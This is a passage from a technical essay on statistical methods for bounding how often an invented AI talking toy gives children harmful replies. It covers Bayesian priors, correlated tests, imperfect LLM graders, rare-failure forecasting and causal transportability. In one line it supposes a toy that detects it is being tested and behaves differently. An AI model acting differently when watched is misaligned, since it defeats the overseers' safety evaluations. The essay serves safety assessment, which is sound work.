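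A simpler fix is to divide one uniform prior's imaginary tests among the groups in proportion to their real tests. Every group then has a mean failure rate of 1/602, which matches the pooled figure. But the prior for provocation becomes Beta(1/30, 1/30), which puts nearly all its weight on the toy failing almost always or almost never. An assessor would struggle to defend that belief, even though the resulting average is sensible.

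### Conservative Bayesian inference

The Beta calculations follow correctly from their priors, but an assessor can defend the posterior only if the prior is defensible. A defensible bound must hold for every prior consistent with what the assessor can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for finding such a bound.

The assessor begins with a probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε. For example, experience with similar toys might justify a 50% probability that the rate is at most one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit this partial belief.

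Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most b, where b is larger than ε. The method finds the prior that fits the partial belief and gives this claim the least support after the tests. Any prior that fits must put probability θ on rates between 0 and ε. The worst prior puts all of it at ε, because a toy with that rate is less likely to produce a clean record than a safer toy, so a clean record raises the probability of that rate less.

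The remaining probability, 1 − θ, has to lie on failure rates above ε. Any part of it between ε and b would support the claim, and any part far above b would shrink quickly after clean tests, because a toy with such a high failure rate would almost certainly have failed one. The worst case therefore puts all of it just above b, where a clean record is as likely as it can be when the claim is false.

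This leaves a prior with only two possible failure rates, which Bayes' theorem updates in one line. After n clean tests, the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proves that no prior consistent with the partial belief gives a lower figure.

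For the toy, let n = 600, ε = 0.001 and b = 0.005. A toy at ε passes all the tests with probability 0.549, and a toy at b with probability 0.049. The clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about 11, whatever θ is. If θ is 0.5, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.549 / (0.5 × 0.549 + 0.5 × 0.049) ≈ 0.92

| Prior belief that the rate is at most 0.001 (θ) | Guaranteed confidence that it is at most 0.005 | Highest possible mean failure rate | Expected harms a year at that mean, 5,000 toys |
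|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.0028 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.0015 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.0011 | 5 |

To guarantee 95% confidence, the assessor needs a θ of about 0.63. The uniform prior reached the same confidence while giving a probability of only 0.001 to rates below 0.001. If the assessor kept only that part of the uniform prior, the guaranteed confidence would be about 1%. Nearly all the confidence under the uniform prior therefore depends on how it spreads probability over the higher rates.

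If the assessor states no prior belief, θ is zero, and the guaranteed confidence is also zero, even after 600 clean tests. This is because the assessor has not ruled out a prior that puts all its probability on a rate of 0.0051, and clean tests would not change that prior. Clean tests also cannot support a bound below ε, however many there are, because the assessor has not said how probability is spread between 0 and ε.

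When b is well above ε, a low θ raises the number of tests needed only moderately. An assessor with a θ of 0.1 would reach 95% confidence after about 1,280 clean tests, and one with a θ of 0.01 after about 1,880. Claims close to ε need more tests. To show a rate of at most 0.002, the assessor with a θ of 0.1 would need about 5,100.

The mean failure rates in the table come from a different worst-case prior, which Bishop and colleagues derived. This prior makes the mean as high as possible by placing the remaining probability where it best combines a high failure rate with a fair chance of passing the tests, which is usually not immediately above b. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is below 0.0005. Before any tests, the highest possible mean is about 0.0105, because if the expert is wrong, the system might fail every time. After 50 tests without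 a failure, the highest possible mean is 0.00057.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against using the worst prior for one question to answer another. If the toy's assessor had a θ of 0.5 and reused the prior from the confidence calculation, the mean failure rate would be 0.0013 instead of 0.0015. The assessor would think this figure was cautious, but it would be too low. The expected harm count in a harm network depends on the mean failure rate, so a prior chosen to give a cautious confidence bound is the wrong input.

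### Failure rates too low to test

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, objected that some systems need failure rates too low for any feasible amount of testing to demonstrate. Bishop and colleagues give the example of flight-critical electronics in airliners, which must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

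A toy does not need to be that reliable, but popular products have the same problem. The next table uses Kaur's sample sizes for 95% confidence. Its last column shows how many of the invented toys would cause an expected 5 harms a year at each failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Hours at ten minutes each | Toys causing 5 harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 | 500 |
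| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

A regulator who would accept 5 harms a year needs about 3,000 test conversations without a harm if 5,000 toys are in use, and about 300,000 if 500,000 toys are in use. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on a sales figure that the assessor does not have.

The main reply to the objection is that tests need not be the only evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues use self-driving cars to show how much a strong prior belief can reduce the testing needed. A study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. If engineers had good reason to be 90% sure beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers,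 conservative Bayesian inference would require only 69 million miles. If they were only 10% sure, it would require 476 million. The method can therefore reduce the testing, but only for an assessor who can defend a high prior belief θ.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows how other evidence can help. Bishop and colleagues recount that the software that shuts the reactor down in an emergency was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted the lower standard based on how the manufacturer had developed the software and on extensive analysis of its code. Later testing supported one in 1,000 with high confidence.

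Much of that evidence has no close equivalent for a talking toy. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that engineers normally make conventional software safe through increasingly rigorous development methods, instead of measuring random failures as they do for hardware. She sees major limitations in applying these methods to AI. An engineer can check a shutdown system's code against a specification, but nobody can yet do the same for everything a language model might say to a child.

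Zhao and colleagues suggest two sources for θ. One is a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. For the toy, this might be a fixed list of subjects on which it plays a recorded reply. The list would help only when the software recognised the subject, and a child can ask about matches without using the word. The other source is the fraction of similar products, developed and checked in a similar way, that later proved to be safe. AI toys have almost no such history, and the published tests found serious failures in several of them, so a θ of 0.9 would be hard to defend, and even 0.1 might be too high for a toy from an unknown maker.

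Bishop and colleagues also consider experts who think a system may have no faults. Even a small prior probability of perfection lets the guaranteed failure rate fall towards zero as tests without failures accumulate. They find this belief plausible for a very simple system with a formal proof of correctness. It is much less plausible for a toy that makes up its own sentences.

### Collections of priors and credal networks

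Salako and Muhammad generalise the method to several partial beliefs at once. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states a probability for each. All the priors that match those probabilities form a *credal set*, and Salako and Muhammad work out which of them gives the worst prediction for any number of past failures and future demands.

They apply this to the example with 4,602 tests, keeping only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Supporting the claim about the next 46 demands then takes 46,861 clean tests instead of 4,602. Other claims and dividing points they try require between about 39,000 and 52,000.

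This tenfold increase comes from treating the uniform prior as an assessor's actual belief, which means being 99.99% certain that the failure rate is above one in 10,000. Few assessors would believe that, and one with good evidence of reliability would need far fewer tests, so caution does not always require ten times as many. But the example shows that the familiar figure of 4,602 depends on the exact shape of a prior that people usually choose for convenience.

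A *credal network* applies the same idea to every table in a Bayesian network. The assessor enters a range wherever a single probability would be hard to defend, and the calculation finds the lowest and highest answers that the ranges allow. In the earlier example of defects and testing, the probability of a defect after no report of one was 13%. If the probability of a defect is 0.2 to 0.4 instead of exactly 0.3, and the probability that testing reveals an existing defect is 0.7 to 0.9 instead of exactly 0.8, the answer lies between 7% and 23%. The 7% comes from assuming the rarest defects and the best testing, and the 23% from the opposite assumptions.

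The ranges widen as they pass through the network because each bound combines the worst values, or the best values, from every table. For the toy, setting θ to 0.1 puts the mean failure rate between almost zero and 0.0028. If between 5,000 and 500,000 toys are in use and the other invented values stay fixed, the expected harm count is between almost zero and about 1,400 a year. Another 600 clean tests would lower the top of that range to about 960, whereas learning that only 5,000 toys were in use would lower it to 14.

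## Repeated prompts, imperfect graders and failures too rare to observe

The upper bound of 0.005 on the invented toy's failure rate assumes 600 independent tests and a perfect grader. Testers often save time by reusing scripts and having a language model grade the transcripts, and both practices can raise the bound. But running one prompt many times can also reveal failures too rare to show up in a single run.

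### Thirty scripts, run twenty times each

Suppose the testers wrote only 30 scripts and ran each one 20 times. The toy's replies differ between runs because a language model's output is partly random, but a script that passes once is likely to pass again. The within-script correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results of one script's runs are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than the results of different scripts, and 1 if every run of a script has the same result.

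Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tests by a "design effect". For R runs of each script:

design effect = 1 + (R − 1)ρ

With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 600 conversations give about as much information as 57 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.005 to about 0.05. For 5,000 toys, the expected number of harms at the upper bound rises from 25 a year to about 250.

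More runs of the same scripts would hardly help. At this correlation, 30 scripts never give more information than 60 independent conversations (30/0.5), however often the testers run them. Running 600 different scripts once each would take the same time and give as much information as 600 independent conversations, provided the scripts were not near-copies of each other.

The figure of 0.05 is approximate, because the design effect describes the spread of an estimated rate, not the chance of observing no failures. If the failure rates of individual scripts follow a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 0.028, which is still more than five times the bound for independent tests.

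A correlation of 0.5 would not be unusually high. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models 99 programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. At the median correlation, the toy's effective sample size would be about 40 and its bound about 0.07. The correlation for a talking toy could be lower, because the study tested programming and used a setting that kept the models' word choices fairly predictable.

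The assessor can't estimate the correlation ρ from the toy's own tests, because that requires results that vary, and all 600 tests were passes. A very safe toy would pass them all at any correlation. The bound is 0.005 if ρ is 0 but 0.095 if ρ is 1, because the 600 conversations then amount to only 30. The assessor has to get ρ from somewhere else, perhaps by running the same scripts on a similar toy that sometimes fails.

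### Doubt about independence

An assessor may think the tests are probably independent without being certain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to this situation. In their model, each test result can depend on the one before. The failure rate is x, and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes. The probability of a clean record is

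P(n clean tests) = (1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

When λ is 1, the part in square brackets equals 1 and the number of tests has no effect. A toy with a failure rate of 0.05 would then have a 95% chance of passing every test, whether there were 600 tests or 6 million. This could happen if every test ran under a condition that does not always hold in use. For example, a filter on the manufacturer's server might work throughout the test week but break down in one week out of 20.

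Salako and Zhao prove that if the assessor gives any probability at all to positive correlation, the guaranteed confidence in a bound eventually falls to zero as clean tests accumulate. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), covers assessors who hold only a partial prior belief, like the θ of the previous section. If φ is the prior probability of positive correlation, and the assessor rules out negative correlation, the guaranteed confidence that the failure rate is at most b is

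θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)]

For the toy, let θ again be 0.5, ε 0.001 and b 0.005.

| Clean tests | Confidence with no doubt about independence | With 1% doubt | With 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 92% | 89% | 79% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 71% | 33% |
| 6,000 | over 99.9% | 11% | 2% |

With 1% doubt, the guaranteed confidence peaks at about 93% after around 1,050 tests, so no number of failure-free tests can raise it to 95%.

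Confidence falls because the worst-case prior gives good toys a failure rate of exactly 0.001. Such a toy would fail about six times on average in 6,000 independent tests, and its chance of a clean record is 0.2%. A worse toy with perfectly correlated results would have a clean record 99.5% of the time, so a long clean record is evidence that the toy is the worse kind.

Even a tiny doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. The 99% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.000047 if the assessor is certain the tests are independent, and 0.1 if the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated.

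There are two exceptions. Confidence does not collapse if the assessor believes the system might have no faults at all, but few assessors would believe that of the toy. A few failures can also eventually raise confidence, because a mixture of failures and passes rules out perfect correlation. After those failures, the assessor needs many more clean tests, but they count as evidence again.

These results describe the worst case that an assessor's beliefs allow, and perfect correlation would be a strange belief about a toy that starts each conversation afresh. Salako and Zhao accept that independence can be reasonable when a system resets between demands. They advise looking for explanations of a clean record other than safety, and using other evidence to rule them out. For example, the tests may have been too easy, or the grader may have missed the failures.

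### Putting the grader in the network

A Bayesian network can represent the grader with an arrow from what happened in each conversation to the grader's verdict. The verdict's table needs two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula connecting them:

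flagged rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

If the grader misses 20% of failures and never raises a false alarm, the toy's upper bound rises from 0.005 to 0.005/0.8, or about 0.0062. Repeated scripts raise the bound much more, and the two effects multiply. With 30 scripts and this grader, the bound is about 0.064, or 320 harms a year from 5,000 toys.

The grader's sensitivity is also uncertain. If the 80% estimate came from catching 16 of 20 known failures, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With independent tests, the bound in the toy example could then be anywhere from 0.0053 to 0.0088.

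Some graders miss far more than 20%. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model used as a grader wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, but the check did not use those notes or the model's scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

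The check caught none of 23 defects, so by the rule of three its sensitivity is at most 13%, with 95% confidence. At that sensitivity, the toy's bound would be 0.038, and as sensitivity approaches zero, the tests no longer bound the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues also found that the check was worst at catching faults that a reviewer can see only by comparing several turns of a conversation. This matters for toys because their safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations.

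### False alarms

False alarms cause a different problem by hiding failure rates well below the false-alarm rate. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and catches 80% of failures. In 600 conversations, a toy that never fails would average 6 flags, and a toy that fails once in 1,000 conversations would average about 6.5. To separate the two toys by two standard errors, testers would need more than 60,000 conversations, even if they knew the false-alarm rate exactly.

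Real false-alarm rates can be much higher than 1%. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio language models safer, compared a language-model grader with human annotators on 500 outputs. The grader missed only 3 of 186 unsafe outputs but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because the subject sounded dangerous. The paper therefore treats its measured rates of unsafe outputs as upper bounds. This is reasonable, but at that false-alarm rate the grader would flag about 82 of 600 conversations with a flawless toy, so an upper bound based on its flags would be of little use.

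An assessor can try to subtract the false alarms by solving the earlier formula for the failure rate:

failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can give impossible values when the failure rate is low. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for a set of film recommendations were negative because the estimate of specificity was based on only three labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of the denominator, so halving the denominator quadruples the variance.

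A Bayesian network never returns a negative failure rate, because its prior allows only values between 0 and 1. But it cannot make up for poor information about the grader. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used a Bayesian version of the correction to compare two test conditions. After allowing for uncertainty about the grader, the estimated difference between the conditions ranged from −0.146 to +0.197.

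Regrading each transcript with the same model adds little, for the same reason that rerunning a script adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

People have to check some of the transcripts. Rereading every flagged conversation removes most false alarms and takes little time when there are few flags, but it does not find failures in the conversations that the grader passed. To estimate the grader's sensitivity, someone has to read a sample of the passed conversations or give the grader transcripts with known failures. Error rates measured on another product may not apply, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders validated on one model's outputs did worse on those of other models.

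### Failure records without the type of failure

A correct verdict can still omit information the assessor needs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. They call data "low-fidelity" when the log records each failure but not its type. They assume the log is otherwise correct, so the study does not cover grader error.

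Salako and Muhammad's study is mathematical and uses invented scenarios. They prove four theorems that give the lowest confidence an assessor can justify, with and without knowledge of the failure types, under two kinds of prior belief. The weaker belief sets a minimum above zero only for the total failure rate, while the stronger one sets a separate minimum for each type of failure.

In the first scenario, the monitor never fails. All four theorems then require the same number of clean decisions for 95% confidence, so the missing detail has no effect. In the second, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions, when the assessor has already reached 95% confidence. To regain that confidence, an assessor who knows the type of failure and holds the stronger belief needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions. The calculations that ignore the type require about a thousandth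 of that. An assessor who knows the type but holds the weaker belief can never regain confidence, because that belief allows for the possibility that an acceptably safe monitor never makes this type of mistake. If so, a single such mistake proves that the monitor is not acceptably safe.

Treating all failures alike can therefore be too optimistic, even when it looks cautious. If the log doesn't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence. This doesn't change the toy's result, because it had no failures in 600 tests. When the first failure occurs, the testers should record whether the toy told a child where to find knives or started a sexual conversation.

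### Failures too rare to appear

One run of a prompt gives a pass or a fail, but the same prompt might produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's *elicitation probability*. The toy's failure rate is the average of this probability over all the prompts that children give it.

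Elicitation probabilities, the chances that individual prompts produce a failure, can distinguish between toys that passed every test. One toy might have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each test prompt, while another might have a one-in-a-thousand chance on several of them. Both would probably pass 600 prompts run once each. Measuring these probabilities would reveal the difference and show how quickly the risk rises towards the worst prompts.

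Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, use this pattern to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score s to the share of prompts that score higher:

ln(share of prompts scoring above s) = a × s + c

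Extreme value theory predicts a line like this for the upper tail of many distributions, including the Gumbel distribution, which gives the Gumbel-tail method its name. The forecast for the worst of n prompts is the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the highest elicitation probability among the toy example's 600 prompts is 1 in 1,000, the tenth highest is 1 in 10,000, and the scores between them lie on a straight line. The method forecasts that the worst of 6,000 prompts would produce a failure about once in 180 runs, and the worst of 60,000 about once in 49.

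Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

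The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, so an assessor who relied on a single forecast could be badly wrong. For a harm network, the average failure rate matters more than the worst prompt. The closest quantity that Jones and colleagues forecast is the probability of at least one harmful answer among n prompts. Their typical error for that probability was a factor of 20 when they started from 1,000 prompts.

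Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The toy's assessor would have to forecast further, because five thousand toys hold a million conversations a year, about 1,700 times the number of tests. With more toys in use, the multiple would be larger.

Small elicitation probabilities also take many samples to measure. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by calculating the chance of one particular harmful sentence from the model's word probabilities. This is quick, but it misses outputs that give the same information in different words.

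### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested how often repeated sampling produces a harmful answer, using five language models and 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

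The 74% is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was flagged as harmful, not the share of answers that were harmful. False alarms could inflate it. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. The same grader produced a much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than one in 10,000, unless the grader was less accurate on Llama's answers.

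To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer to correct for the change:

estimate = average of [P(answer | original model) / P(answer | altered model)] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model does so with probability 0.1. In 500 samples, the original would most likely produce no harmful answers. The altered model would produce about 50, with an average weight of 0.001, and the estimate would be 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. In tests, this approach matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works poorly if the altered model seldom produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original would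 give, because a few answers with very large weights then dominate the estimate.

The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so the toy's assessor would need help from the manufacturer or its supplier. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model rather than an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities as low as one in a billion and breaks each into a product of larger ones, as a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten steps.

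Testers still need varied prompts, even with better estimates for individual ones. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability went from about 1 in 8 million to 0.28. A very low elicitation probability for a tester's question about matches may therefore be weak evidence of how the product would answer the same question in a child's words.

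Angell and colleagues could still use estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest. But they had split the rewordings at random, so both groups came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test prompts and prompts in use come from one distribution, and leave differences between them to later work. If the toy's test prompts are scripts written by adults, both methods estimate what would happen with more scripts from those adults, which may differ from what happens when children talk to the toy.

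## When people use the product differently from how it was tested

The invented toy's 600 clean conversations bound its failure rate for the mixture of subjects that the testers chose, but children choose their own. The failure rate in use is an average weighted by the usage mix:

failure rate in use = sum, over all kinds of use, of (failure rate in that kind × its share of use)

In the next table, we assume we know the toy's true failure rate in each kind of conversation, and that 20% of real conversations are provocation instead of the 2% we assumed earlier. All the numbers are invented.

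| Kind of conversation | True failure rate | Share of tests | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 1 in 10,000 | 83.3% | 72% |
| Dangerous or intimate subjects | 1 in 1,000 | 13.3% | 8% |
| Deliberate provocation | 1 in 50 | 3.3% | 20% |
| Weighted failure rate | | 0.0009 | 0.0042 |

The same toy fails almost five times as often in homes as in the tests. With 5,000 toys in use, the expected number of harms is about 21 a year instead of 4. The tests would probably not reveal the problem, because a toy with these failure rates has a 59% chance of passing all 600.

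A Bayesian network can represent the effect of a change in the mix of uses only if it has a separate failure rate for each kind of use, because a single pooled rate gives the same answer for any mix. With the three separate uniform priors used earlier, increasing provocation from 2% to 20% of use and cutting ordinary play to 72% raises the expected harm count from about 18 a year to nearly 60.

The mix of uses matters less for a product that performs about equally well at everything. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* varied the balance between two sets of reading questions. The reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o changed a lot because its accuracy differed widely between the two sets, while the reliability of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little. The toy had no failures in any kind of conversation, so its tests cannot show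 which of these models it resembles.

### When re-weighting is valid

The weighted average is correct only if each kind of use has the same failure rate in homes as in the tests. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such an assumption holds. They complain that researchers usually list reasons a result might not carry over but seldom state the assumptions that would allow it to.

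Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at each age. New Yorkers are older on average. To predict the effect in New York, a researcher can weight the result for each age by that age's share of New York's population:

effect in New York = sum, over all ages, of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

Demographers have used this calculation for over a century. It relies on people of the same age responding in the same way in both cities.

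Pearl and Bareinboim represent this assumption in a *selection diagram*, a causal diagram with an extra variable for the difference between the two populations. An arrow runs from the extra variable to anything whose causes may work differently in the two places. For the toy, the extra variable is the setting, which is either the test laboratory or a home. If the setting affects failures only by changing what people talk about, the diagram is

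setting → kind of conversation → failure

and re-weighting is valid. If anything else about the setting changes how failures arise, the diagram needs a second arrow:

setting → failure

Re-weighting does not correct for whatever that arrow represents, which could be a software update, a child's mumbling or the toy detecting that it is being tested. The missing arrow is therefore the important part of the first diagram, and the assessor needs a reason to leave it out.

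Data on the usage mix cannot provide that reason. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with an example in which the researcher has measured language skill instead of age, but only age alters the effect of the treatment. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and have better language skills because they learn to read earlier, the effect is the same in both cities and needs no re-weighting. If they have better language skills because they are older, the effect may differ. The language-skill data can be identical in both cases.

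The label "provocation" could mislead the toy's assessor in the same way. Suppose the toy fails in 1 of every 1,000 short provocative conversations and 1 of every 20 hour-long ones. If 10% of the testers' provocative conversations were long, the failure rate in testing was about 0.006. If half of the children's are long, the rate in homes is about 0.026, more than four times as high. Weighting by subject would not account for this difference. The assessor could correct for it by treating short and long conversations as separate kinds of use, but each kind would then have fewer tests.

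A toy can also influence the mix, as Kumma did by introducing sexual subjects itself. In such cases, Pearl and Bareinboim's formula uses the shares that would occur with the treatment in place. Here, those are the shares in conversations with the toy being assessed, and records from a different toy could give the wrong weights. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that what people type in open-ended chat depends partly on the model's replies and the interface design, so writing down a distribution of inputs does not establish that future conversations will follow it.

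### What "causal" adds to a Bayesian network

An ordinary Bayesian network only has to reproduce the probabilities of observations. An assessor can often reverse an arrow without changing any prediction, as long as the probability tables change to match. In a causal network, the arrows also represent what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables. To calculate the effect, the assessor removes the arrows into that variable, sets its value and leaves the other tables alone. Pearl writes this as do(x), to distinguish it from observing x.

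In an invented example, the toy has an optional filter. Half of households are careful, and their children seldom provoke the toy. Parents switch the filter on in 80% of careful households and 20% of the others. The filter prevents a fifth of failures in each group, and all households talk to the toy equally often.

| Failures per 1,000 conversations | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Careful households | 0.8 | 1.0 |
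| Other households | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Average among households that chose this setting | 1.28 | 3.4 |
| Average if every household had this setting | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Families with the filter on have 62% fewer failures than families with it off. If a regulator made the filter compulsory, failures would fall by only 20% compared with no filter at all, because most of the observed difference arises from careful parents choosing the filter. The last row of the table comes from the re-weighting formula, which weights each type of household by its share of all households instead of its share of those that chose the setting.

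*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from automated driving, in which light and weather both affect how many objects a camera system misses. In the paper's probability tables, the miss rate is 5.5% overall. It would rise to about 5.9% if every scene were bright and the weather stayed as it was, even though the miss rate in bright scenes is only about 4.8%. That rate is lower because the system does better in sunshine, and 83% of bright scenes are sunny, compared with 60% of all scenes.

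An engineer who relied on the correlation might brighten the camera's images before the system analysed them. In the example, this raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Moving the images towards medium brightness, based on the causal calculation, lowers it to 5.39%. The differences are small, and Gansch and colleagues used illustrative probabilities rather than measurements from a real car. They call for validation with real data. Their example shows that a correlation can lead an engineer to make a harmful change, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

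A causal diagram does not guarantee that laboratory results can be carried over to homes. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) identifies the simplest case in which results cannot carry over. In the toy example, this is the case where a hidden trait such as carefulness affects both the choice of filter and the number of failures, and the filter may also work differently in homes. The paper constructs two models that agree on every laboratory experiment and on everything an observer could record in either setting. In the second setting, however, the intervention produces the outcome every time in one model and half the time in the other. An assessor could not tell which model was right from any number of laboratory tests and usage logs, and would need to run an experiment in homes or find a good reason to believe that the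 filter works the same way there.

### A bound when the shares are uncertain

If only the shares differ, an assessor can bound the failure rate in use without knowing the rate in each kind of conversation. Let q be the failure rate in one kind, t its share of tests and u its share of use. Multiplying and dividing each term of the weighted average by t gives

failure rate in use = sum of q × u = sum of (u/t) × q × t

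Replacing every u/t with the largest one can only increase the total, so

failure rate in use ≤ largest u/t × failure rate in the test mix

If provocation makes up 20% of real conversations and 3.3% of tests, the largest ratio of real share to test share is 6. The toy's upper bound rises from 0.005 to 0.03, and the expected harms from 5,000 toys at that bound rise from 25 to 150 a year. With the earlier usage mix of 90% play, 8% dangerous subjects and 2% provocation, the largest ratio is 1.08, for ordinary play, and the bound rises only to 0.0054.

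The failure rate in use reaches the bound only if all of the toy's failures occur in the kind of conversation with the largest ratio. Such a toy would be extreme, but 20 tests of provocation without a failure cannot rule it out.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, reach the same result by a different method. They consider systems that shut down nuclear reactors. The usual calculation for these systems requires test demands in the same proportions as real ones. Bishop and Povyakalo instead consider every combination of failure rates that would give a test record with no failures a probability of at least 5%, and find the combination with the highest failure rate in use.

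A standard approximation makes this easy to solve. If n is the number of tests of each kind, the failure rates must satisfy

sum of q × n ≤ 3.0

where 3.0 is the number from the rule of three. This works like a fixed budget. Raising the failure rate of one kind by a given amount uses up the budget in proportion to its number of tests, and raises the rate in use in proportion to its share. The worst case spends the whole budget on the kind with the most use per test:

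upper bound = largest u/n × 3.0

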